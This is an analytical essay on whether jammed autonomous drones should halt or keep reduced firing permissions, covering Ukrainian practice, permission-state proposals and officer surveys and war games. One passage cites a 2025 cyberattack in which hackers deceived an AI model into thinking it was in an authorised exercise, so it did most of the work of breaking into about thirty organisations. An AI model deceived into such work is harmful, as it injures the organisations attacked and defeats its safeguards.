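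Soldiers in Bondar's study wanted as much autonomy as would help them but expected people to keep making the decision to attack. CSIS found that in a typical FPV strike in 2026, a commander still made that decision and three to six people worked on one drone. Manufacturers are more eager for autonomy. The Fourth Law hopes that the first three stages of its five-stage plan will let a pilot launch a drone and mark a point on a map; the drone would then fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence. The last stage would automate takeoff and landing, so that drones guarding a trench could launch themselves at incoming enemy drones. But the company's first product leaves the choice of target to the pilot, and the company is adding the other functions one at a time.

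Some of the restraint comes from fear that the drones will make mistakes. Euromaidan Press found that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if false identifications could kill people on their own side. This matches Hall's argument that soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust. "Walrus", a developer with Ukraine's National Guard, said both armies already had the necessary technology but were not using it widely, and expected that to change within 18 months.

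The limits that Ukrainians and Russians are known to have used mostly apply before the drone attacks:

| Weapon | Last human choice | What a person can do after that |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Steering, until impact | Turn it away unless the cable breaks |
| VGI-9 drone | Marking an object on the screen | Make small corrections if the link holds |
| Spiderweb drone that lost its signal, by the SBU's account | The route and the designated target | Nothing, unless the link returns |
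| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, by Ukrainian accounts | The gas station and the kinds of object | Nothing, because it has no antenna |
| Ukrainian drones in the 2024 test, by their maker's account | The area | Nothing, because they have no link |

The area in the 2024 test comes closest to a halt rule, if the drones really would have stopped at its edge. In his published remarks, Kokhanovskyy does not explain how it was enforced. Accounts of these weapons mention no time limit, though a small drone's battery limits how long it can fly. Neither army has announced a rule that makes a drone break off an attack when it loses its link after lock-on, though either might be keeping one secret. Terminal guidance is designed to let the drone continue the attack in that situation.

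### What necessity changed

For three years, the usual response to jamming in Ukraine was to move the decision to attack slightly earlier, from impact to lock-on. A pilot still picked the vehicle, but could no longer change the decision in the last seconds, when jamming would often have prevented that anyway. This evidence does not support the simple prediction that jamming drives armies to remove people from the decision to attack.

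Neither army seems to have thought it worth keeping a rule that drones halt when they lose their link once the drones could continue without a pilot. When a lost link still prevented an attack, it was usually because the drone had no marked target and no software to find one. That was a technical limit rather than a rule, and better software removes it. The V2U, the Molniyas and Ukraine's own tests suggest that such software is starting to be installed, though the public record shows this on a small scale compared with the hundreds of thousands of drones that Ukraine alone uses every month.

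An army with Ukraine's problems would want drones that choose their own targets even if nobody could jam them. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia hunts its drone pilots. A cable protects the link, but each drone still needs its own pilot, who has to stay within reach of the front. Walrus pointed out that with autonomous drones one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once.

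## Proposals to narrow a weapon's permissions instead of stopping it

In Ukraine, drones that could finish an attack without a pilot were generally meant to do so. Several American writers have proposed that a weapon that loses its link should lose permission for some actions, above all firing, but keep it for others, such as scouting or flying home. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, made the most detailed proposal in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the American military academy.

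### Shrink at once, recover slowly

Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions an autonomous weapon's software may carry out without new input from a person. A loitering munition might start its flight with permission to navigate, transmit, track vehicles and attack certain types of vehicle inside an area a commander has approved. Suppose jamming then cuts its link, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the camera's view. The software should immediately withdraw every permission that depended on the missing information. Other military writers had already argued for this step, and Oktenli focuses mainly on what must happen before a permission is restored. The proposal has four parts and follows the rule "contract immediately, but recover deliberately".

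Designers would first list the conditions required for each kind of action. Navigation might need only a working motion sensor, while an attack might need a recent view of the target, two sensors that agree, a reliable position and no protected site nearby. Lawyers and testers would examine these conditions before the weapon entered service, because there would be no time for a legal review just before a strike.

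Under this proposal, a weapon loses a permission as soon as a required condition fails. It regains the permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, an operator has sent new instructions, or some combination of these. One clean camera frame after thirty seconds of corrupted ones should not be enough to restore it.

A restored permission would also last only as long as the evidence for it remained valid. Suppose a drone regains permission to attack a truck, which then drives behind a warehouse. If a similar truck comes out on the other side, the software would have to identify it from the beginning. The same would apply if the drone's estimate of its own position changed, or if it started using a new version of its recognition software. This rule would help with a weakness in the 2023 American directive, under which a drone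 could lock onto the wrong truck and its makers could still call the drone semi-autonomous.

Finally, testers would attack the recovery process. They would jam and spoof the weapon and show it decoys. They would also plot its permissions second by second to check whether it lost permission to attack when it should have, and whether the enemy could restore that permission too early.

Oktenli does not propose a single recovery time for all weapons. A short-range defence system under attack by dozens of missiles may have to recover within moments, while a loitering munition near houses can wait much longer.

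### Why a brief clean signal should not restore permission

At the edge of a jammed area, a radio link may fail and return many times a minute. If the same threshold governs both losing and regaining a permission, the software will keep withdrawing and restoring it, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Thermostats avoid a similar problem by using two thresholds, a technique engineers call hysteresis. The heating might come on at 19 degrees and go off at 21, so a small draught doesn't switch it every few seconds.

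An enemy can also cause the flickering on purpose. A jammer might transmit for nine seconds and then pause for one. If one second without jamming restores permission to attack, the drone regains it every ten seconds, and the enemy could time the pauses for when a decoy is in view. If the drone needs five seconds in a row without jamming, permission never returns under this pattern.

But the five-second requirement also makes it easier to keep the drone from firing. A jammer that transmits for one second in every five leaves gaps of only four seconds, so it can block recovery while staying silent 80 percent of the time. Oktenli argues for slow recovery on the grounds that intermittent jamming can cost less and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, but those same advantages count against slow recovery when the jammer's aim is to keep the drone from firing.

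New instructions from an operator could reduce that drawback. A short encrypted command might get through in a four-second gap, and a jammer can block it but cannot easily forge it. The operator would still need a current picture to know whether an attack was justified, and that takes longer to send than a command. Restoring permission carelessly can be as dangerous as never withdrawing it. In 2003, a Patriot launcher fired as soon as an officer returned it to readiness.

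Oktenli's recovery rules have not been proved in combat. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's funding submission to DARPA, states that no fielded system adjusts an autonomous weapon's authority in proportion to the quality of its information. The submission lists 13 simulations. It also lists four provisional patents, so Oktenli may have a financial interest in the idea. *Research Platform* describes the test bed, which adds physical sensors and six levels of permission. Such experiments can show whether the software follows its rules, but not whether soldiers would leave the rules switched on.

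### A commander's intent for machines

A drone that is not allowed to fire needs something else to do. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute had addressed this a year earlier in *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), also published by the Modern War Institute. American officers give their subordinates a "commander's intent", a short statement of what an operation should achieve and the key tasks it requires, so that they can adapt if the plan fails or they lose contact with headquarters. Corbett suggests loading a version of this into drones before launch.

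In Corbett's fictional example, a ground unit has to find several enemy systems, ranked by importance, so that artillery can destroy them. It launches drones with cameras, and jamming quickly cuts them off from their operators. Each drone then follows its stored tasks, flying in turn to the areas where planners expect the targets to be and comparing what its camera sees with the ranked list. If satellite navigation has failed too, it works out its position from motion sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings. When it recognises a listed system, it calculates the system's coordinates, then flies back towards where it lost its link and on towards the operator until contact returns. It then reports the coordinates and receives new tasks.

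The drone in this story never fires, so although its report will probably lead to an artillery strike, a person has a chance to check the target first. But if the drone has to fly five kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour to leave the jammed area, its report is five minutes old when it arrives. A dug-in howitzer will probably still be there, but a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be more than three kilometres away.

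Corbett says that the necessary technologies exist separately but that no single military drone combines them. The word "intent" also overstates what the drone receives. A lieutenant who knows that he is holding a bridge so a convoy can cross can leave when the convoy takes another road, but a drone with a list of tasks would keep watching the bridge unless someone had foreseen the change and written a rule for it. Stewart (2022), writing about orders in the Canadian Army, asks whether a statement of intent should lead subordinates to one particular solution or set boundaries within which they find their own. Boundaries are easier to turn into instructions for a machine, because software can check whether the drone is inside an area or past a deadline.

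*Synthesized Command & Control*, a May article in Breaking Defense (2026), proposes encoding a commander's authority as constraints, numerical weights and rules that respond to circumstances. A constraint to avoid a school would forbid the weapon from attacking near it whatever the target is worth, but if avoiding the school is only a weight, a valuable enough target can outweigh it. An army that wanted its limits to hold when a weapon loses communications would need to express the important ones as constraints.

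Permissions can also vary with the place and the target. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes orders a commander might give, ranging from only searching for the enemy inside a defined area to finding and destroying targets there in a war against a strong opponent with no civilians present. Petraeus and Flanagan's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, gives the example of autonomous weapons that may attack armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor but need a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If jamming cuts the link, the weapons can keep attacking vehicles elsewhere in the corridor but must hold fire on targets within that distance.

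### How a halt rule rewards jamming

If an army's drones stop attacking whenever they lose their links, an enemy that knows this can protect a headquarters or a column of tanks by switching on a jammer, without shooting down any drones. It can do this when it most needs protection, such as while the tanks cross a river, and use the same jammer again the next day. A stronger jammer protects more of its forces. If the enemy's own drones have no such rule, it can keep attacking while the other side's drones circle overhead or fly home.

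Petraeus and Flanagan make the strongest case against waiting for a link. Petraeus is a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. They write that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that jamming or spoofing will disrupt the link within minutes. They expect future formations of autonomous weapons to keep attacking inside preset boundaries when jamming cuts links across whole sectors of the front. In their view, "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They still want commanders to set time limits, forbidden actions and conditions for aborting a mission.

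Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021) that if a rule required people to supervise every attack in real time, commanders might choose less precise, unguided weapons and kill more civilians. Work was not discussing lost links in particular, but his argument also applies to them, because an officer whose drones will not attack a village where communications are jammed may shell it instead.

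The Pentagon has nevertheless given up at least one such weapon. According to CNAS, it developed and successfully tested the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Defence leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link could have let a person check its targets, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack. The Pentagon made this choice before Russia and Ukraine began jamming each other's drones every day, so the decision is only modest evidence of what American commanders would accept now.

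Oktenli replies that the enemy will jam anyway, and that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged only lets it attack on worse information, without defeating the jamming. Oktenli argues that designers should decide before the mission which useful actions a jammed weapon may still take. It might lose permission to fire but continue to navigate, follow a target, relay data, move to a better position or return. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agree, but need outside confirmation to attack other kinds.

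This answers only part of the objection. A drone that may film but not fire still cannot attack a tank column protected by a jammer, but the column is safe for less time if the drone can carry the column's position out of the jammed area to an artillery unit. Jamming also exposes the jammer, because a powerful transmitter is easy to detect. An army could let its cut-off weapons attack military jammers and little else, much as the Harpy attacks radars. The enemy would then have to move its jammers often, use them in short bursts, or place them where an attack would endanger civilians, such as on an apartment roof. Even this permission would therefore need limits on where it applied.

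*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, though it accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail. A law requiring a person to approve each attack would let a jammed weapon scout or return but not fire, even on a jammer. Oktenli's exceptions could remain legal if setting the target types and area beforehand counted as human involvement.

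### An invented example

Simple arithmetic can show how much a halt rule reduces a weapon's effectiveness, and when. The numbers below are invented, partly because the hit rates reported from Ukraine are too disputed to use.

An army launches 100 weapons, each of which can attack once. A weapon with a working link hits a valid target 60 percent of the time and a wrong one, such as a civilian car or a friendly vehicle, 1 percent of the time. A weapon without a link hits a valid target 40 percent of the time and a wrong one 5 percent of the time. The remaining weapons miss or find no target.

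If the enemy jams 20 of the weapons and they all halt, the other 80 score an average of 48 valid hits and 0.8 wrong hits. If the jammed weapons continue, they add eight valid hits and one wrong hit, for totals of 56 and 1.8. If the enemy jams 90 instead, the ten weapons that still have links score six valid hits and 0.1 wrong hits under the halt rule. If the jammed weapons continue, the totals are 42 and 4.6.

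Under both light and heavy jamming, the halt rule gives up eight valid hits for each wrong hit it prevents, because the 40 percent rate of valid hits is eight times the 5 percent rate of wrong ones. But the army loses a much larger share of its valid hits under heavy jamming, 36 of 42 (six in seven) compared with eight of 56 (one in seven) under light jamming. A commander who thinks eight valid hits don't justify one wrong hit should halt the weapons in both cases, but will find it much harder to do so when the enemy is jamming nearly everything.

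Narrowing a weapon's permissions changes the trade-off between hitting valid targets and hitting wrong ones. Suppose half of the jammed weapons halt and the other half continue, but only against targets that are very hard to misidentify. The weapons that continue still hit valid targets 40 percent of the time, but hit wrong ones only 0.5 percent of the time.

| What jammed weapons do | Valid and wrong hits, 20% jammed | Valid and wrong hits, 90% jammed |
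|---|---|---|
| All halt | 48 and 0.8 | 6 and 0.1 |
| Half continue, against unmistakable targets only | 52 and about 0.9 | 24 and about 0.3 |
| All continue | 56 and 1.8 | 42 and 4.6 |

Under heavy jamming, the narrow permission recovers 18 of the 36 valid hits lost under a full halt and adds only about 0.2 wrong hits, a ratio of 80 to one. Letting the remaining weapons continue as well would recover the other 18 valid hits but add about 4.3 wrong ones, a ratio of roughly four to one. The overall average of eight to one obscured this difference between easy and difficult targets.

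In the example, each weapon the enemy jams spares it an average of 0.6 valid hits if jammed weapons halt, 0.4 under the narrow permission and 0.2 if they all continue. The enemy therefore has an incentive to jam under every rule, but it avoids three times as many hits per jammed weapon when they always halt as when they always continue.

The example makes halting look somewhat worse than it would be in practice, because it treats a halted weapon as useless. A drone that flies home can attack again the next day, and one that reports a target may still lead to a hit. On the other hand, the example leaves out the shells an impatient commander might fire instead.

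### Targets that are hard to mistake

The narrow permission is useful only if there are enough such targets. Work describes an unusually clear case at sea, the CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979. It sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, civilians had nothing at that depth for it to hit, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

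Few targets on land are as simple. A camera may recognise a T-72 tank but cannot tell whose it is from the model alone, because both Russia and Ukraine use T-72s. The crew may also be surrendering, or the tank may be a wreck with medics beside it. An air-defence radar or a jammer is easier to identify by its signal, but a force might face hundreds of trucks and guns for each one. If only a tenth of the jammed weapons in the example could find unmistakable targets, the total under heavy jamming would be about 10 valid hits, not 24, and the pressure to widen the permission would return.

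### Whether a weapon can detect its own mistakes

All these proposals depend on the weapon detecting that its information has worsened. A lost link is easy to detect with a timer. Spoofed navigation signals are harder to detect, and errors in target recognition can be harder still. Recognition software may give a high score to an object that was not in its training images, such as a harvester under a tarpaulin. The weapon would then keep its permissions because no sensor has failed.

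Errors of this kind would reduce the benefit in the example. With 90 weapons jammed, 45 continue because their software has classified a target as unmistakable. If the software is wrong about one in five of those targets, nine weapons face difficult targets, for which the example implies an error rate of 9.5 percent. The expected number of wrong hits then rises from about 0.3 to 1.1, which is still far below 4.6 but more than three times what the commander expected.

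Designers can check independent sources of information against each other, such as a satellite navigation position and camera images of the ground. Different sensors are not always independent, since an ordinary camera and a heat camera might both mistake a heated inflatable tank for a real one. Adding conditions also gives the enemy more ways to take away permission to fire. If an attack requires six conditions, and each holds 95 percent of the time independently of the others, all six hold only about 74 percent of the time.

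In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute (June 2026), Oktenli recommends putting the permission check outside the AI system, perhaps in separate hardware. The article cites a 2025 cyberattack in which hackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations. If the same software chooses a weapon's targets and restrains it, an enemy who deceives the software may also remove the restraint. A separate check would make the weapon wait before a high-stakes attack and abort if authorisation did not arrive in time. But the check does not improve the evidence, so a good decoy can fool both the check and the targeting software if they rely on the same camera.

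The June version is also closer to an ordinary halt rule. It requires a person to approve strikes that risk irreversible harm, such as those near protected civilian infrastructure. When the link is down, nobody can approve them, so the weapon must hold or abort. The August article permits more attacks without a link, provided that readings from several sensors agree.

Brennan Deveraux of the U.S. Army War College argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that people exercise judgement when they design a weapon, give it a mission, and decide where and when to use it, so the Pentagon should not fixate on what an operator can do once the weapon is active. Deveraux proposes training and certifying the staff who plan these missions, limiting the types of target and situation for which the weapon may be used, working through a checklist before each mission, and investigating when something goes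 wrong.

Limits set before launch do not depend on the weapon detecting its own errors. If planners forbid attacks on trucks, a drone that correctly identifies a truck will not attack it, with or without a link, though a badly deceived drone may still mistake a truck for a tank. Such limits cannot adjust when smoke covers the area or a sensor breaks, and Oktenli's shrinking permissions would help in those cases. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since planners could set the weapon's widest permissions before launch and its sensor readings could only narrow them.

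### Deception

An enemy that learns which targets a cut-off weapon may attack might build decoys of them, which would waste the attacker's weapons without necessarily harming civilians. If half the valid hits by jammed weapons in the example landed on decoys instead, the total under heavy jamming would fall from 24 to 15. The enemy could also change how real targets look. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military.

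Forces could respond by updating the software, which the participants thought might sometimes have to happen within hours. But software trained to recognise a tank covered in tyres might also mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a tank. A target class that was hard to mistake could become easy to mistake, and lawyers would have little time to decide whether the changed weapon needed a new review. Oktenli's third requirement would at least prevent a drone's existing permission from carrying over to the new software.

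American test policy covers part of this problem. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to include attempts to deceive AI systems, to study how weapons perform in degraded states, and to support ways of returning a weapon to "safer modes" if it performs badly. Testers must also withhold some test data from the developers, including examples unlike the training data. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds runtime assurance, in which a simpler monitor generally restrains complicated software during operation. Oktenli argues that the manual and Directive 3000.09 already require most of what the proposal needs, except a standard test of how permissions change over time. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. CSIS notes that the directive is now on a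 fixed revision cycle.

### Changing the settings in wartime

Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. A force that can correct its recognition software every two weeks can just as easily shorten the recovery time from five seconds to one, or add trucks to the list of targets that jammed drones may attack, without needing a new weapon.

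Commanders would face strong pressure to widen a weapon's permissions. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that human checks in Ukraine have already eroded because there are more targets than operators can review. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. A commander in that position who widened the permissions would see the benefit almost immediately, as enemy vehicles stopped advancing. The harm would be harder to see because a drone without a link sends back no video of what it hit, so even an honest commander could conclude that the wider setting had caused no mistakes.

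Locking the settings in hardware would make them harder to loosen, but also harder to correct when the enemy changes its disguises. An army could instead let units tighten the settings themselves but require a coded approval from headquarters to loosen them. That approval would have to arrive quickly. Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to use autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels, and a unit that waited two days for a code while under attack would have good reason to look for a way around the requirement. Minuteman crews in the early 1970s needed no workaround because they already had the means to unlock their missiles.

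## What officers choose in surveys and war games

Engineers can give a weapon wide or narrow permissions for when its link fails, but officers will choose the settings. Researchers have studied what officers want through surveys and war games, in which players make decisions in a fictional conflict. These studies often mix up three things. Officers may trust a machine, meaning that they expect it to perform as promised. They may be willing to use it, even if they don't trust it, because the alternative is worse. They may also be willing to let it fire when nobody can contact it. Several studies measure trust or use, but no known published study has tested whether officers would let a weapon fire without a link or would keep a rule that stops it.

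By about 2010, Pentagon officials were discussing whether a drone that had lost contact should come home, attack targets chosen beforehand or attack new ones. Scharre, who drafted the 2012 directive, told the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, that the question came up in the debate over the X-47B, a drone that the Navy then hoped to arm and fly from aircraft carriers. The Navy later gave up on arming it. Researchers who survey officers have mostly asked about other things.

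### Trust among senior American officers

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, ran the most detailed survey, which he describes in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023 he questioned officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war against an equal opponent in which the Army adopts a new AI technology. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its purpose, how much it acted on its own, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. After each description, the officers rated their trust in the technology from one to five. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral.

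Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person, a gap of about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Precision mattered slightly more. Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for the maximum. Civilian deaths mattered most. Between the lowest and highest numbers of deaths, trust fell by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale.

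The officers' written comments were harsher than their ratings. One wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight," yet the average trust rating for fully autonomous systems was above neutral. That average includes harmless uses such as collecting intelligence, so it probably overstates trust in autonomous weapons. Lushenko found that combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by 0.12.

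*Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute essay by Lushenko on the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. It describes the officers as a convenience sample, chosen because they were available, that does not represent the American military as a whole. The essay treats the results as evidence about battlefield machines, while the later article treats them as evidence about AI that advises leaders on strategy. The officers had read only about a "military technology", so some may have imagined a drone and others a planning tool. The nine features did not include a lost link, so an officer rating a fully autonomous system could have pictured one with a supervisor watching over a perfect connection.

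Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no measurable difference to the officers' trust. The American public seems to react differently. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39 percent supported developing AI weapons, rising to 53 percent if another country was working on them. However, Gallup asked about support, while Lushenko asked about trust, and a Chinese programme may give people a reason to want a weapon without giving them a reason to expect it to work.

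An officer could therefore give a weapon a low score for trust and still ask for it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve AI weapons they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. Officers' distrust may not be enough to keep such weapons out of use.

### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with a less accurate system, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. The essay does not give the size of the difference.

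Senior officers may be more cautious because they have seen technology fail, because they would have to answer for a mistaken strike, or because they grew up with different technology. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. If experience is the cause, cadets will probably become more careful as they rise, whereas a difference in upbringing would make the armed forces more trusting as older officers retire. Senior officers write the rules and junior officers operate the weapons, so senior officers could impose a halt rule that their lieutenants think unnecessary.

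In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how often cadets change their decisions after receiving advice. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail of each aircraft in a set of pictures whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that might be wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. They did so 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a group of 702 people of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human.

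Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help people judge how far to rely on AI. However, the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the comparison group identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect skill at recognising aircraft.

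In some rounds, the researchers told participants that their team could not reach them, and gave them neither advice nor a chance to change their answers. These comparison rounds are the closest any of these surveys comes to a broken link. But the participants had lost contact with an adviser, not with a weapon, and the researchers did not ask them whether to fire.

In an ethics class that the Center for Public Integrity visited in 2019, West Point cadets wrote something closer to a halt rule. About 100 cadets had by then programmed miniature robot tanks to pop balloons representing enemy fighters and spare those representing civilians. Once started, the tanks acted on their own. Some cadets made their tank turn around whenever it detected a civilian, even though it then lost its chance to hit the enemy. Others made theirs so aggressive that it also destroyed civilian balloons. The class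 was not a controlled study, and no enemy was shooting back. Still, cadets with much the same training disagreed widely about how much of a mission to give up for safety.

### Australian cadets and the missing armies

Australian cadets were more reluctant. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019. The Canberra Times article *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* gives the number as 800. The researchers asked whether the cadets would deploy in a team that used robots on a combat mission, and varied how independently the robots could act. When the robots had the most independence, most cadets were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" to go.

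A cadet who deploys beside a robot might be its first victim if it makes a mistake, but might worry less about launching a drone that puts other people at risk twenty kilometres away. The survey is therefore better evidence that soldiers want protection from their own machines than that they would refuse to use autonomous weapons. Galliott and Wyatt also asked about robot features that cadets might want, such as confirmation that the robot had interpreted a command correctly and a display of its confidence in its decisions. Both features need a working link unless the cadet is standing next to the robot.

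More recent Australian research deals with software that advises soldiers, who are present and make the choice themselves. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) describes an experiment at the same academy in which an AI vision system identified vehicles, people and the objects they carried as they approached a checkpoint. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, examines whether such tools lead soldiers to make better decisions.

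Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, note that evidence on how automated combat affects military personnel is still limited. It is especially scarce outside English-speaking countries. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers, who weighed much the same factors as the Americans, and research on South Korean soldiers, which he describes as less experimental. No comparable public experiment with Russian, Ukrainian or Chinese officers is known. This is a serious gap, because Russian and Ukrainian officers know the most about fighting under jamming.

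### Ground controllers under fire

For *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), a study of trust in drones, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed American joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes near their own troops, and the joint fires observers who help them. Respondents' answers varied with the danger in the scenario, and they preferred crewed aircraft when troops were under fire. In some scenarios, 63 percent preferred a crewed aircraft, according to the study's figure as quoted in War on the Rocks.

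These drones were flown remotely, so the controllers' doubts were partly about pilots who did not share their danger. The controllers might well trust a drone with no pilot even less, but their answers do not show that.

Several writers disputed the findings, especially drone operators, who had their own reputation to defend. One reply in War on the Rocks cited the battle for Raqqa in Syria, where a commander described "endless demand" for drones to support ground troops, even though other aircraft were available. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) argued that troops would learn to trust drones. The demand at Raqqa is good evidence that soldiers will use drones in a hard fight, but weaker evidence of what they prefer, because a unit under fire may ask for every aircraft it can get.

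### RAND's game of thinking machines

A war game can put players under some pressure because their decisions affect what happens to them later in the game. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, is based partly on one such game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, later published a summary of each turn. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia, with China on one side and the United States, Japan and other allies on the other. Both sides had many autonomous systems.

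The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and sent mostly machines into danger. China left many decisions to AI, but people still crewed many of its ships and submarines because it had not finished modernising them.

The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised China's forces. This made little difference because the old-fashioned carrier could operate without the system. American and Japanese ships then set their missile defences to full autonomy and held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China only watched. Then, on its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not work out what the move was for, and it failed.

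China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down the uncrewed aircraft that the allies sent to hunt its submarines. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets lost people and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

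RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. The published sequence of events better supports another explanation, which Sasakawa also discusses. The Chinese side may have thought destroying machines was safe because nobody would die, but doing so brought the allies closer to killing a crew. The allies decided to sink the submarine after losing several machines, and that decision does not look like a reaction at machine speed.

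RAND also found that players changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve. A commander might therefore remove a halt rule to signal resolve to the enemy, even if the weapon's performance gave no reason to. One drawback of the allies' more cautious arrangement, in Sasakawa's judgment, was that it let China decide when the conflict would escalate.

One game is very little evidence for any of this. To find out whether that arrangement caused the escalation, RAND would have needed to replay the scenario many times, with people making China's decisions in some games and AI making them in others. A more patient American player might have left the submarine alone. War on the Rocks argues that a game played once or twice is useful mainly for showing how and why the players reach their decisions. By that standard, the Americans' confusion over the lone destroyer is more informative than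 China's victory.

### Later games

Some later games do not involve the decision to let a weapon fire. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform in small battles. Their performance depends partly on the abilities that the rules give them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from early 2023 that varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS ran these games as a randomised trial, a clear advance on a single game, with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security.

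A larger game did ask players to choose between automatic and human firing. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players came from government, the military, industry and academia, according to *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas). Small Chinese vessels are harassing an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's commander asks to switch on an AI defence system. The teams could recommend letting the AI choose targets and fire, letting it choose targets while a person fired, or leaving both to people. They could also recommend various orders to hold fire. In the scenario, full autonomy would make the system 25 to 30 percent more effective.

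The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats with 70 to 85 percent accuracy and others that its accuracy was 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well its crew had trained. Neither difference detectably changed what the teams recommended. In Lushenko's survey, by contrast, greater precision clearly increased trust.

The results may differ partly because Lushenko's officers each rated nine systems and could notice when the precision changed, while each team in the game saw one accuracy figure and had nothing to compare it with. The game could also have missed a fairly large effect. If the 48 teams split evenly between the two accuracy levels, and about half chose a given option, the two groups would have to differ by about 28 percentage points before the result could be distinguished from chance. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume that whatever changes trust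 will also change an order to fire.

Aquatic Tiger, a two-day game that the Atlantic Council ran in November 2025, comes closest to the problem of lost communications. Former American officials, scholars and industry experts fought a simulated war over Taiwan with long-range undersea drones (Garlauskas, 2026). The drones had to stay submerged and mostly silent to avoid detection, so they depended on instructions that planners gave them before launch. The American team used them heavily, and swarms sank Chinese ships in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan. At the northern end of the Taiwan Strait, the team relied mainly on drones because it did not want to risk its few attack submarines. In the strait itself, China destroyed the drones faster than the Americans could replace them.

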